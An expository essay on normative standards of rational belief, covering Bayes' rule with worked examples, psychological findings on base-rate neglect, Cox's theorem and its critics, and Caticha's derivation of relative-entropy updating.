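# Ideal rational belief: what an agent ought to believe, and whether one standard can bind every reasoner

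## What a reasoner believes and what it ought to believe

An ideal standard of rational belief sets out what an agent ought to believe, given its evidence. An agent here is anything that holds beliefs and reasons from them, usually a person. People's beliefs often differ from the ones their evidence supports, because people forget things, miscalculate, or believe what they would like to be true. The standard is a norm, which means it concerns how beliefs should be, so these failures don't by themselves show that it is mistaken.

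In *Quantifying Rational Belief* (2009), the physicist Ariel Caticha considers someone who is confused about a question and wants guidance on what to believe. Finding out what that person already believes, perhaps by watching how they gamble, would not help. Caticha is interested instead in "beliefs as they ought to be". In *Towards an Informational Pragmatic Realism* (2014), he adds that real humans are seldom rational even in the very limited sense of avoiding obvious inconsistencies.

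How people reason, what standard their reasoning ought to meet, and what advice helps them get closer to that standard are separate questions. Psychologists study the first with experiments. Such experiments alone cannot settle the second, because a mistake does not become good reasoning when most people make it. On the third, useful advice may look quite unlike the standard. A formula might give the correct way to combine two pieces of medical evidence, while the best way to help a doctor combine them is to restate the figures as numbers of patients. The philosophical dispute is mainly about the second question, although evidence on the other two often enters into it.

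### What the idealisation includes

Rationality involves responding correctly to the evidence one has, and nobody has all the evidence. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, explains that this is why philosophers do not model the ideally rational agent as someone who believes everything true and nothing false. A juror who hears only misleading testimony may believe as she ought and still reach a false verdict. A gambler who feels certain that the next number will be red does not believe as he ought, even if he turns out to be right.

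The ideal agent is therefore an imagined reasoner free of some human limits, but not of ignorance. It has unlimited memory, time and computing power, so it never makes an arithmetic mistake or overlooks a conflict between two of its beliefs. It also responds perfectly to what it learns. In Christensen's description, wishful thinking and personal likes and dislikes have no influence on its beliefs, which respect both the evidence and the logical relations among the claims it has considered. It is still uncertain about many things, and sometimes wrong about them, because it has seen only part of the world.

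Nobody could be such an agent, and critics have asked why rules for an imaginary being should matter to anyone else. Christensen replies that people can fall short of the standard without being to blame. When people call a man with paranoid schizophrenia irrational, they do not imply that he could do better. The standard can also mark one end of a scale rather than serve as a self-help manual. Perfect efficiency does this for cars, since no engine reaches it but, other things being equal, closer is better. Christensen goes on to find problems with this picture when agents doubt their own reasoning. Caticha similarly compares the ideal agent to a frictionless plane, which physicists find useful even though it does not exist.

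"Ideal" can also have a more modest meaning. Pasnau (2013), in *Epistemology Idealized*, argues that for most of the history of epistemology, philosophers such as Aristotle and Descartes tried to describe an epistemic ideal and then chart how people fall short of it. Pasnau wants to revive that project, but with an ideal suited to human powers and the world people live in, rather than one that only a god might achieve.

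### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

Belief often comes in degrees. A mechanic, for example, can think a fault unlikely without ruling it out. A degree of belief, or credence, is how strongly an agent believes a proposition, usually expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). On a widely held view, an ideal agent's credences obey the rules of probability. If the mechanic's credence that a machine is faulty is 0.01, then their credence that it is not faulty must be 0.99. Philosophers call this kind of agreement among an agent's beliefs coherence.

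Suppose an engineer looks after a machine fitted with an alarm. Before the alarm sounds, the engineer's degree of belief that the machine has a fault is 1%. This is the prior, the degree of belief held before a given piece of evidence comes in. The alarm sounds for 90% of faults, but it also sounds on 5% of the occasions when there is no fault. Both figures are conditional probabilities, which are probabilities of one thing supposing that another is true. They are written P(alarm | fault) = 0.9 and P(alarm | no fault) = 0.05. If the alarm sounds, how strongly should the engineer believe that there is a fault?

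Once the alarm sounds, the engineer's ideal degree of belief that the machine has a fault is about 15%. Among 10,000 machines like this one, about 100 have a fault, and the alarm sounds on 90 of them. It also sounds on 5% of the 9,900 working machines, or 495. So 90 of the 585 alarms are genuine, or about 15%. Answering 90% would confuse the probability of an alarm given a fault with the probability of a fault given an alarm, and the two can be very different.

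Bayes' rule gives the same result without the counting. It follows from the product rule of probability, by which the probability that two things are both true equals the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Since the order makes no difference, P(fault) × P(alarm | fault) must equal P(alarm) × P(fault | alarm). Dividing both sides by P(alarm) yields the rule:

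P(fault | alarm) = P(fault) × P(alarm | fault) / P(alarm)

The denominator, P(alarm), adds the probabilities of the two ways the alarm can sound, so the calculation is (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.154.

This calculation only relates degrees of belief that the engineer already held before the alarm sounded. A further principle, conditionalization, says how those beliefs should change. On learning E, an agent should adopt as its new degrees of belief its old degrees of belief conditional on E. The engineer moves from 1% to 15%, and the new figure is called the posterior. Someone could accept the arithmetic and still deny that agents must always change their beliefs in this way, so philosophers treat conditionalization as a norm that needs its own defence.

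The alarm was strong evidence, but a fault remained improbable because its prior probability was very low. The alarm was 18 times as likely to sound with a fault as without one (0.9 against 0.05), so it multiplied the odds of a fault by 18, from 1 to 99 up to 18 to 99. If a second alarm of the same quality sounded, and its errors were independent of the first alarm's, the engineer's posterior of 15% would become the new prior and rise to about 77%. Even if the machine did have a fault all along, the engineer who stopped at 15% after one alarm made no mistake, since that was the right response to the evidence at the time.

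### How people answer such questions

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised the cab problem, a well-known test of whether people's probability judgments follow Bayes' rule. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) examines it at length. In the problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness identifies it as Green. When the court tests the witness under similar conditions, the witness names each color correctly about 80% of the time. People asked for the probability that the cab was Green tend to give much higher answers than Bayes' rule does.

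Bayes' rule gives 41%. Bar-Hillel put the question to 52 people, and their median answer was 80%. Some 36% of them gave the witness's accuracy and ignored the proportions of cabs, while only about 10% came near 41%. Most of the participants in Bar-Hillel's research were applicants to the Hebrew University who answered as part of their entrance exams, so they presumably had good reason to try. Psychologists call the proportion of Green cabs a base rate, and the error of ignoring it base-rate neglect.

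The same numbers in a different story gave a different result. Bar-Hillel told 39 people about a pumping station with two motors. One motor had caused 85% of past breakdowns and the other 15%. A testing device that was right in four cases out of five pointed to the more reliable motor. The median answer was 40%, almost exactly correct. Bar-Hillel concluded that people can combine two sources of uncertainty but ignore a base rate when they think it is irrelevant, and a motor's record of breakdowns seems more relevant to the case than the number of cabs in a city. The effect was not dependable, however, and median answers ranged from 38% to 75% across seven stories designed to make the two kinds of information seem equally relevant.

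The participants may have had their own ideas about witnesses, and 41% is correct only for someone who takes the court's figures at face value. *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) describes an earlier experiment that avoids much of this problem. Two groups read the same five personality sketches and judged how likely it was that each man was an engineer. One group, of 85 people, learned that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The other, of 86, learned that the proportions were reversed. However much a reader thinks a sketch reveals, Bayes' rule implies that the odds in the two groups should differ by a factor of 5.44, so someone who would say 50% in the first group should say about 84% in the second. The actual averages were 50% and 55%. When participants had no sketch, they used the base rates properly.

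Money and practice do not eliminate base-rate neglect. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave 64 students a problem with the cab problem's numbers and a chance to win $25 for accurate answers. At the first attempt, 56.3% ignored the base rate and 4.7% gave the correct answers. After 200 rounds in which they saw the true outcome each round, their average answer had fallen from 64% to 54%, still well above the correct 41%. Another 64 students, who saw the outcomes but never the base rate or the accuracy figure, finished closer, at 46%.

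Presenting the numbers differently can help more. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, review a study that asked physicians about a disease affecting 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false positive rate. If the test catches every real case, a person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Only 18% of the physicians gave that answer, while 45% answered 95%. When a later study stated the problem in counts of people, 72% of its participants answered correctly. Both studies judged answers by the same standard, but the counts made it easier to meet. Johnson and Tubau caution that success with such formats varies widely between studies. They also consider base-rate neglect too simple as a general explanation of the errors, because some people make the opposite error and report only the base rate.

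### Where the positions part

The alarm problem has a clear answer because it supplies every number in advance. Philosophers disagree about what rules an ideal agent should follow without those numbers, and some doubt that numbers are always appropriate. The philosopher of science John Norton questions whether a single number can capture the richness of a belief, and whether any two beliefs can always be compared. Caticha sets out Norton's objections and tries to answer them.

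Even if the rules of probability are the right ones, they may not fix a single answer. Suppose two engineers have read the same maintenance records, but one starts with a prior of 1% and the other with 5%. After the alarm, the first should be at 15% and the second at about 49%. Both are coherent and have conditionalized correctly. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with this, while others hold that the shared records support only one prior and that at least one of the engineers has misjudged them.

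Another disagreement is about whether the rules of inference should be universal. Caticha wants rules that apply to every subject and every rational agent, arguing that narrower rules would fail when people know little about a problem, which is when they most need them. Norton holds instead that local facts justify inductive inferences. On this view, facts about these machines and this alarm justify the engineer's conclusion, and a universal rule of inference adds no further support.

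Coherence requires a reasoner to be certain of every logical truth, including those no human will ever work out. It is not obvious that a reasoner with a finite brain and limited time is obliged to attempt this. Perhaps it should get as close as possible, or perhaps a different standard applies. The answer depends partly on where the standard gets its authority. Caticha justifies the criteria on purely pragmatic grounds, as provisional tools that scientists should replace when they find better ones. If this is right, we still need to explain why the standard should bind an agent who does not share the purposes those tools serve.

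## The case for one set of inference rules for all subjects

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued that anyone who reasons consistently with degrees of belief must, in effect, follow the rules of probability. Edwin Jaynes, also a physicist, based his approach to statistics on this result, known as Cox's theorem, and Caticha has since reworked the proof. All three wanted rules of inference that would apply to any subject, as the rules of logic do.

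### The argument from ignorance

Caticha sets three criteria for a framework of inference. Its assumptions should have wide appeal and apply universally. It should not refute itself, so if a reasoner can work out a conclusion in two ways, the results must agree. It should also be useful in practice, which he takes to mean it must allow quantitative reasoning. He aims to avoid some forms of irrationality that are obvious enough for almost everyone to recognise, rather than to define rationality.

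His main argument for universality is that narrower rules "would fail when most needed", when people know little. An engineer who knows a machine well can use a method suited to it. With an unfamiliar machine, the engineer first has to infer from slight evidence which specialised method is suitable, and can't use a specialised method for that inference without already knowing that it applies.

Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, compares plausible inference with deductive logic. Mathematicians would have made little progress if they had needed new rules of logic for each new field. Because the same rules work nearly everywhere, people can reason with some confidence about things they have never studied.

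People can follow the same rules and hold different beliefs. An engineer who has heard the alarm may be at 15% while a colleague who hasn't is still at 1%, and Caticha would accept both. Jaynes set stricter requirements for an imaginary robot that reasons sensibly. As Terenin and Draper (2015) report in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, the robot must take account of everything it knows and assign the same probabilities whenever it knows the same things.

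The argument from ignorance explains why universal rules would be useful, but it doesn't show that any exist, or that they would give good answers to someone who knows very little. In *Why Not Bayes*, Norton argues that probability can give such a person very bad answers. His example is the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's explanation of why there is anything at all. Van Inwagen argues that only one possible world is empty while infinitely many contain something, so if we spread our belief roughly evenly over all of them, the probability that there is nothing is zero. Norton calls this a fallacy because we can't reach such a strong conclusion from almost no information.

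A defender of universal rules can fairly reply that the mistake is spreading belief evenly, which Cox's theorem doesn't require. But this reply weakens the argument from ignorance, because without starting probabilities the rules offer little guidance in the very cases where Caticha wants to use them.

### Deriving the rules of probability

Caticha begins with a wide range of possible systems for handling degrees of belief and discards those that lead to inconsistency. He assumes that if a is more believable than b, and b more believable than c, then a is more believable than c. Real numbers can represent such a ranking. Using them excludes circular rankings and pairs of beliefs that nobody can rank. At this stage the numbers only put propositions in order. They need not lie between 0 and 1, and he has not yet given a rule for combining them.

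Caticha assumes that an agent's degree of belief in "a or b" is some function F of its beliefs about a and b, and that its degree of belief in "a and b" is some function G of them. Each function may use up to four numbers: [a|c], [b|c], [a|bc] and [b|ac], where [a|c] is the degree of belief in a given background information c, and bc means "b and c". He leaves the form of the functions open, except that they must be smooth, so that a slight change in one belief never makes another jump. This assumption rules out any system in which an agent's belief in a compound claim has no fixed relation to its beliefs about the parts. Since F and G are the same for all propositions, it also rules out combining beliefs about machines in one way and beliefs about diseases in another.

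**The rule for OR.** Suppose that at most one of three parts has failed: the pump, the motor or the sensor. Because the failures exclude one another, [a|bc] and [b|ac] both take the value for total disbelief, and F depends only on the other two numbers. Let x, y and z be the engineer's degrees of belief in the three failures. To find how strongly to believe that one of the three parts has failed, the engineer can combine the pump with the motor and then bring in the sensor, or combine the motor with the sensor and then bring in the pump. The order makes no difference to the claim, so the results must agree:

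F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Mathematicians call a function associative if it gives the same final result whether x and y or y and z are combined first. Averaging is not associative. If x, y and z are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the final result is 0.275 when x and y are averaged first and 0.2 when y and z are.

The general solution is F(x, y) = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + φ(y)), where φ converts each number to a new scale and φ⁻¹ converts the result back. Every rule that passes the test is therefore addition on some scale. For example, someone who records beliefs as the squares of probabilities might combine 0.04 with 0.09 to get 0.25. This is addition on the square-root scale, where 0.2 plus 0.3 is 0.5.

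The person might as well use the second scale all the time, since the conversion keeps every proposition in the same order. Caticha compares this with temperature. Many scales can rank objects by how hot they are, but physicists prefer the Kelvin scale because it makes their equations simpler. On the new scale, which he writes as ξ, beliefs in mutually exclusive claims simply add up:

ξ(a or b|d) = ξ(a|d) + ξ(b|d)

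Under the sum rule, total disbelief has the value 0, because adding an impossible alternative to a claim does not make the claim more believable.

Associativity alone doesn't determine how to combine beliefs. For example, taking the larger of two beliefs as the belief in "a or b" gives the same result however the beliefs are grouped. This rule has a kink where the two beliefs are equal, so Caticha's smoothness assumption excludes it. Van Horn's statement of the underlying mathematical result also requires the function to be strictly increasing, meaning that raising either belief always raises the result. He notes that some people reject this requirement for AND.

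**The rule for AND.** Caticha next asks which of the four numbers G should use to set the belief in "a and b". The separate beliefs in a and b aren't enough. Someone may believe in heads, tails and rain tomorrow to degree one half each, but one toss can't land both heads and tails, while heads and rain can both happen. [a|c] and [a|bc] don't work either. If a is "X is big" and b is "X is big and green", neither number reflects how likely X is to be green. Using only [a|bc] and [b|ac] is worse, because when a and b are the same claim, both numbers express certainty, and the agent would have to believe every claim equally.

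The remaining option calculates the belief in "a and b" from the belief in a and the belief in b given a. This matches how people check a joint claim, since they look at a first and need to look at b only if a is true. Caticha argues that any rule using three or four of the numbers reduces to one of the simpler kinds. Van Horn had earlier found no completely compelling reason to prefer this option to the more complicated ones, and chose it because it was simple and many people found it natural.

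The form of G follows from another fact of logic. "a and (b or c)" means the same as "(a and b) or (a and c)". Let b and c exclude one another, let u be the belief in a, and let v and w be the beliefs in b and c given a. Working out the same belief in both ways gives

G(u, v + w) = G(u, v) + G(u, w)

This excludes the idea that a joint claim is as believable as its weaker part. If u is 0.5, v is 0.3 and w is 0.4, the weaker-part rule gives 0.5 on the left and 0.7 on the right. A smooth function satisfies the equation only if it is proportional to its second argument, so G(u, v) = A(u) × v for some A. To find A, let b be something already certain given a. Then "a and b" is exactly as believable as a, and A(u) must be u divided by the value for certainty. If we set that value to 1, we get the product rule:

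p(a and b|d) = p(a|d) × p(b|ad)

These rules yield Bayes' rule, but they don't supply anyone's priors. Caticha uses relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, to work out how beliefs should change. Some philosophers instead defend the rules of probability with arguments about betting or accuracy.

### What universality adds to the proof

The engineer's two calculations must agree only for degrees of belief that the engineer could hold, but the solution for F depends on the equation holding for all values of x, y and z. An agent that considers a finite number of propositions has only a finite number of degrees of belief, and the gaps between them allow rules that are not probabilistic.

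The computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed such a case in 1999, in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*. He worked with Cox's own version of the argument, which applies the associativity equation to AND. His example has 12 possible outcomes, each with a weight, in four groups of three. The agent's degree of belief is a share of the total weight, as in ordinary probability, except when the agent takes as given a set that includes the whole fourth group. Then a very small amount of weight, δ, moves from that group's first outcome to its second.

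| Relative weights in the group | Belief in the first outcome, given the first two | Belief in the first two, given all three | Belief in the first outcome, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, the agent's rule for AND combines the second and third columns to give the last one. Suppose we use this rule to combine the beliefs 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. Combining 3/5 and 5/11 first gives 3/11, and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19. Combining 5/11 and 11/19 first gives 5/19, and combining 3/5 with that gives (3 − δ)/19. The answers differ, so the rule is not associative, and no change of scale can turn it into multiplication.

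The agent never reaches this contradiction, because those three beliefs never follow one another in a single chain among the 12 outcomes. Halpern proves that the rule can also be smooth and increasing, and the agent's beliefs in a claim and its negation always add up to 1.

Caticha accepts the mathematics but replies that the rules must serve every rational agent, whatever the subject and whatever the agent knows. Other agents have different information and therefore different degrees of belief, which together fill the gaps. Eventually some agent will hold the degrees of belief 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in a chain, and Halpern's rule would give that agent two different degrees of belief in the same claim. Caticha also relies on universality when he rules out the more complicated forms of G, because that argument assumes each degree of belief can vary while the others stay fixed.

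Even one proposition can require infinitely many degrees of belief. Van Horn imagines a point on the edge of a right-angled triangle and asks how plausible it is that the point lies on the vertical side. The answer should move smoothly from implausible to very plausible as the triangle changes from wide and low to tall and narrow. So a finite list of propositions gives a finite number of degrees of belief only if we also limit what the agent might learn about them.

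Halpern himself proved that universality can rescue Cox's theorem. Theorem 5 of *Cox's Theorem Revisited* assumes that an agent uses the same functions for AND and NOT across a family of domains, or sets of possible outcomes. It also assumes density, meaning that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, some domain in the family contains a chain of three beliefs as close to those numbers as we like. Given further conditions, such as continuity, a single change of scale then turns the agent's beliefs into probabilities in every domain. Each domain can be finite, as long as there are infinitely many of them.

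Halpern still finds the density assumption unnatural. No finite domain can satisfy it alone, and many of the domains that matter in computer science are finite. Someone interested in just one finite domain would have to consider many others, or add irrelevant events such as coin tosses, to make the proof work. He also points out that density rules out any scale of belief with finitely many levels. A doctor who sorts diagnoses into seven levels, from impossible to certain, would not meet the theorem's conditions.

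Van Horn replies that Halpern gives no reason for wanting so few gradations, and that a logic for a single domain would have little value. A reasoner with a small memory might have a reason, but Caticha's ideal agent has no such limit. Neither side disputes the proofs. The theorem shows that if one set of rules has to serve every subject, and the other premises hold, then those rules are the rules of probability. Because the need for a single set is a premise, not a conclusion, someone content with separate rules for separate subjects can accept the theorem.

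Terenin and Draper look for a less abstract assumption than density. They complain that most correct proofs of the theorem don't even cover the roll of two dice. Their version requires that rules that work for an event also work when the event is repeated. Repeating an uncertain event many times produces joint claims as close to impossible as we like, which helps to supply the missing degrees of belief. Repetition is a more familiar idea than density, but the agent must still consider events beyond the ones it set out to reason about.

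### Whether one number can measure a belief

In *Probability Disassembled*, Norton (2007) questions the premises of Cox's theorem one by one, including the assumption that any two beliefs are comparable. For example, an engineer might have no idea whether a pump is more likely to fail this year than a new restaurant is to close, and may not think the two equally likely either. Halpern also calls comparability a strong assumption.

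Caticha answers that people can compare propositions in too many ways, rather than too few. They can rank propositions by how plausible, desirable, relevant or long they are. He agrees that no single number could capture all of this. He claims only that one number can measure the intensity of a belief, which by definition can only be greater or smaller.

This answer explains what the number is for, but it assumes that every belief has a single intensity. Transitivity doesn't justify this assumption, because a ranking can be transitive and still leave some pairs unranked. A family tree, for example, puts ancestors before descendants but doesn't put cousins in any order. Caticha admits that some preconceptions are unavoidable and says the test is whether the resulting system proves useful. Van Horn adds that one number is the simplest choice and lets people make decisions by maximising expected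 utility, a standard method that weighs each outcome's value by its probability.

The statistician Glenn Shafer raised a related objection, which Van Horn discusses. In Shafer's theory of belief functions, fully describing someone's attitude to a claim takes two numbers, one for belief in the claim and one for belief in its negation, and both can be low. Someone with no evidence about whether there is life around the star Sirius can have zero belief that there is and zero belief that there isn't.

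Caticha's function F is incompatible with Shafer's account of ignorance, which lets a person have zero belief that there is life around Sirius and zero belief that there isn't. The person is still certain that there either is or isn't life there, so F would have to combine 0 and 0 into certainty. Suppose the person also has zero belief that Sirius has planets with life, zero belief that it has planets without life, and zero belief that it has planets at all. Then F would have to combine 0 and 0 into 0. No function can give two different results for the same inputs, so anyone who accepts Shafer's account will reject F before the derivation starts.

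This also limits Caticha's answer to another of Norton's objections. Cox assumed that an agent's belief in a claim fixes its belief in the negation, and Norton, whom Caticha quotes, calls this assumption "alien and arbitrary". Caticha avoids assuming it by starting from OR. But a claim and its negation exclude each other, and one of them is certain to be true, so once F is strictly increasing, belief in the claim still fixes belief in its negation. Caticha therefore derives the disputed premise instead of assuming it, and a critic who rejects it still has a reason to reject F.

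Shafer argued that a single number can't represent ignorance consistently. If the possibilities are life and no life, dividing belief equally gives life a probability of 1/2. If they are life, planets without life, and no planets, life gets 1/3. Van Horn replies that the two lists reflect different information, because the second includes the fact that life requires planets. But someone may have known this all along and not mentioned it. Van Horn concedes that statisticians have proposed many ways of representing ignorance and have not agreed on one. The sum and product rules are compatible with either answer, so the difficulty is in choosing a prior, not in the rules.

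### The logic underneath the theorem

Colyvan (2004), in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem*, objects that the theorem assumes the law of the excluded middle, according to which either a proposition or its negation is true. Caticha also uses this law when he divides *a* into "*a* and *b*" and "*a* and not *b*". Some logics don't include it. In intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians prefer, one can assert "*a* or not *a*" only with a way of establishing one or the other. Colyvan concludes that the theorem doesn't prove that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty.

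Vague claims could be a problem for using one set of inference rules on every subject. If Jim is five feet eleven inches tall, it isn't obvious that "Jim is tall" must be either true or false. Van Horn restricts his system to claims that are definitely true or false, such as "Jim is over six feet tall". He suggests replacing a vague claim with a precise one about what somebody said, such as "Mary said that Jim is tall". This may work well enough when the vague claim is evidence, but it helps less when the question is whether Jim is tall.

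Probability can still be used when the logic changes. Weatherson's *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* defines a class of probability functions for any given logic, with the usual ones as a special case. In the intuitionistic version, "a or not a" need not be certain, so degrees of belief in a claim and its negation need not add up to 1. Colyvan's objection therefore leaves open that every agent should use something like probability. But if different subjects require different logics, they will also require different versions of probability, and no single set of rules will fit them all.

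### A proof that does not begin with numbers

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, proves a similar theorem from fewer assumptions. He doesn't assume that degrees of plausibility are real numbers, that they form a dense set, or that any two are comparable. He asks how to extend classical logic to uncertain conclusions, and requires the extension to keep four features of the original:

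- Logically equivalent statements are interchangeable, both as premises and as conclusions.
- Introducing a new symbol as shorthand for an existing statement doesn't change the plausibility of anything else.
- Adding irrelevant information to the premises makes no difference.
- If the premises guarantee that b is true whenever a is, but not the reverse, then b is strictly more plausible than a.

From these requirements, Van Horn proves that the plausibility of a claim must correspond to the proportion of possible cases in which the claim is true. Each possible case is a way of making the basic propositions true or false that agrees with the premises. If the only premises are that a die has six faces and has landed on an odd number, the plausibility that it shows 1 or 2 is 1/3.

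This answers Norton's worry about comparability better than calling intensity a tautology does, because comparability now follows from the proof. The theorem also goes further than Cox's by fixing actual numbers. If the premises contain no information about Sirius, the plausibility of life there is 1/2. If they contain only the information that life requires planets, three cases remain and the plausibility drops to 1/3. These two figures troubled Shafer, but here they are the correct answers to different questions. Anyone who thinks ignorance shouldn't produce a definite number has to reject one of the four requirements, most likely the one about new symbols, which helps make a claim and its negation equally plausible when nothing favours either.

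The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had rejected the same way of counting cases because it seemed to make learning impossible. Suppose we examine a thousand ravens and all are black. If every combination of colours counts equally, the probability that the next raven is black is still 1/2. Van Horn replies that the premises leave out our belief that ravens' colours have something in common. He shows how to add premises that link the observations to an unknown shared proportion, so that past cases affect the prediction.

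This solves Carnap's problem, but what we learn from experience then depends on premises that the four requirements don't provide. Van Horn leaves open whether all of a person's background knowledge could be written as such premises. He also assumes universality from the start, since a single plausibility function covers every subject and may use only the stated premises. His theorem drops several assumptions that critics disliked, but keeps universality.

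### Whether the proof assumes its conclusion

Norton objects to every proof of this kind because the premises of a valid deductive argument must be at least as strong as its conclusion. So the premises of Cox's theorem, or of any replacement for it, already contain the claim that beliefs should follow the rules of probability, or something stronger. He expects any defence of these premises to rest on a further assumption that also needs defending. He thinks we would do better to assume the rules of probability openly and skip the proof.

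The point about logical strength applies to every deductive proof, including those in geometry, and people still learn from them. Someone may agree that the order of combining three claims shouldn't matter without noticing that this leads to addition. The proof gives them a reason to accept a rule they might otherwise have thought arbitrary. Norton's objection that the premises need support is stronger. Few people would dispute the premise about order, but the requirement that one function cover all subjects is close to the claim he denies.

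Caticha expects better pragmatic criteria to lead to better science, which will in turn improve the criteria, and he offers no deeper foundation for them. This stops the regress by giving up the claim that the premises are necessary truths. It should satisfy someone who wants one quantitative method for every subject and is willing to judge it by its results. But it gives Norton no reason to want such a method, and his view that local facts justify inductive inferences is an argument for doing without one.

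## How the same approach changes beliefs when evidence arrives

The rules of probability don't by themselves determine how beliefs should change when evidence arrives. Caticha looks for an additional rule for changing beliefs that is just as universal.

He defines information as whatever constrains rational belief. On this definition, a message carries no information if it agrees with what the agent already believes or comes from a source the agent considers unreliable. If the message is surprising and the source seems reliable, the agent has to revise its beliefs to match the message. Judgments about sources can be wrong, so false reports can also count as information. A shortage of computing power isn't information, because it affects only how closely a real reasoner approximates the ideal answer.

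Some information doesn't fit Bayes' rule directly. The engineer can conditionalize on an event, such as the alarm sounding. But the information that these machines run for 400 hours between faults, on average, is a restriction on the probabilities themselves, and many probability distributions satisfy it. To choose among them, Caticha proposes the principle of minimal updating, according to which an ideal agent's beliefs should change only as far as new information requires, and not at all without it. He argues that what an agent learned in the past is valuable, so the agent should keep it until new evidence makes it obsolete.

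### From minimal updating to relative entropy

To apply this principle, an agent needs a way to compare changes of belief. Caticha ranks all the distributions that satisfy the new information by how preferable they are given the prior. He assumes the ranking is transitive, so numbers can represent it. S[p, q] is the score of a candidate distribution p when the prior is q, and the agent adopts the candidate with the highest score. Three requirements determine the formula for S.

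Caticha calls the first requirement locality. Suppose exactly one part of a machine has failed, and the engineer's degrees of belief are 0.5 for the pump, 0.3 for the motor and 0.2 for the sensor. A test then raises the sensor's figure to 0.6 but doesn't favor the pump over the motor or the motor over the pump. The figures for the pump and motor should stay in the ratio 5 to 3, so they become 0.25 and 0.15. Caticha proves that a scoring rule with this property must add up separate contributions from each possibility.

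Coordinate invariance means that the ranking shouldn't depend on how the agent labels the possibilities. An engineer can describe a pump by its flow rate or by the time it takes to fill a tank, and the same candidate should rank first either way. Changing from one description to the other multiplies p and q by the same factor, so p/q stays the same. Caticha combines this with the rule that beliefs don't change without new information, and concludes that S must have the form ∫ q Φ(p/q) dx, where Φ is a function still to be determined.

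The last requirement is independence. If the engineer believes that two machines at distant sites fail independently, and receives a separate report about each, it shouldn't matter whether the engineer analyses them together or one at a time. This leaves only Φ(z) = −z log z, and so

S[p, q] = −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] dx

For a finite list of possibilities, the integral becomes a sum. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the scores of independent systems add up. S is 0 when p and q are the same and negative otherwise, so maximising it means choosing the acceptable distribution closest to the prior. Many writers drop the minus sign and minimise the result, which they call relative entropy.

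Jaynes had used entropy to assign probabilities, treating it as a measure of missing information, but critics could ask why that measure was the correct one. In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson instead wrote axioms for the method of updating itself, based on the idea that two ways of solving a problem should give the same answer. Caticha (2008), in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*, credits them with identifying the right goal. However, they assumed that an agent should maximise something. Caticha explains why there is something to maximise by ranking candidate posteriors, an idea he took from John Skilling. He also drops Shore and Johnson's requirement that there always be exactly one best posterior.

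*Entropic Updating of Probability and Density Matrices* (Vanslette, 2018) later derived the same formula from fewer assumptions. It uses two criteria, locality and independence, and does not assume coordinate invariance separately.

Like Cox's theorem, these derivations depend on universality. In the 2008 version, the axioms at first allow a family of formulas that differ in the value of one constant. Caticha rules out using different constants for different systems by imagining a system in a distant galaxy. Because it is independent of every system on Earth, it must have the same constant as each of them, so they must all have the same constant. His reason for assuming a universal formula is again pragmatic, since he argues that people can't generalise at all without risking a wrong generalisation.

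### Conditionalization as a special case

Before the alarm sounds, the engineer doesn't know whether there is a fault or whether the alarm will sound, so the prior covers all four combinations. When the alarm sounds, the new information is that the probability of "alarm" is 1. This gives no reason to change the engineer's belief in a fault given an alarm, so by locality it stays at about 15%. Since the alarm is now certain, the engineer's belief in a fault also becomes about 15%, which is the result Bayes' rule gives.

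The same reasoning covers uncertain evidence. Suppose the room is noisy and the engineer is only 80% sure that the alarm sounded. The probability of a fault is about 15.4% if the alarm sounded and 0.1% if it didn't. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives about 12.3%. Philosophers call this method Jeffrey's rule, after Richard Jeffrey, and Caticha derives it in the same way.

This gives conditionalization the separate defence it needs, but the defence is only as strong as locality, which is very close to the claim it supports. Anyone who doubts that the engineer must keep the old conditional belief of 15% will doubt locality for the same reason.

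### A die with an average of 4.5

Jaynes illustrated the method with a die. A fair die averages 3.5 spots over many throws. Suppose we learn only that the long-run average for a particular die is 4.5. What probability should we give each face?

Many answers fit. The die might land on 4 half the time and on 5 half the time, but to believe this we would have to rule out four faces without any evidence against them. If we start from equal probabilities and minimise relative entropy, we get:

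| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the one before. We can see why the ratio is constant by taking a little probability from faces 1 and 3, in equal amounts, and giving it all to face 2. The average stays the same, so the information allows the change. At the best distribution, no small change of this kind can bring us closer to the prior. This is true only when the square of face 2's probability equals the product of the probabilities of faces 1 and 3, so the probability must rise by the same ratio from face 1 to face 2 as from face 2 to face 3. The same argument applies to any three consecutive faces. A bump at face 4, for example, would require further information about that face.

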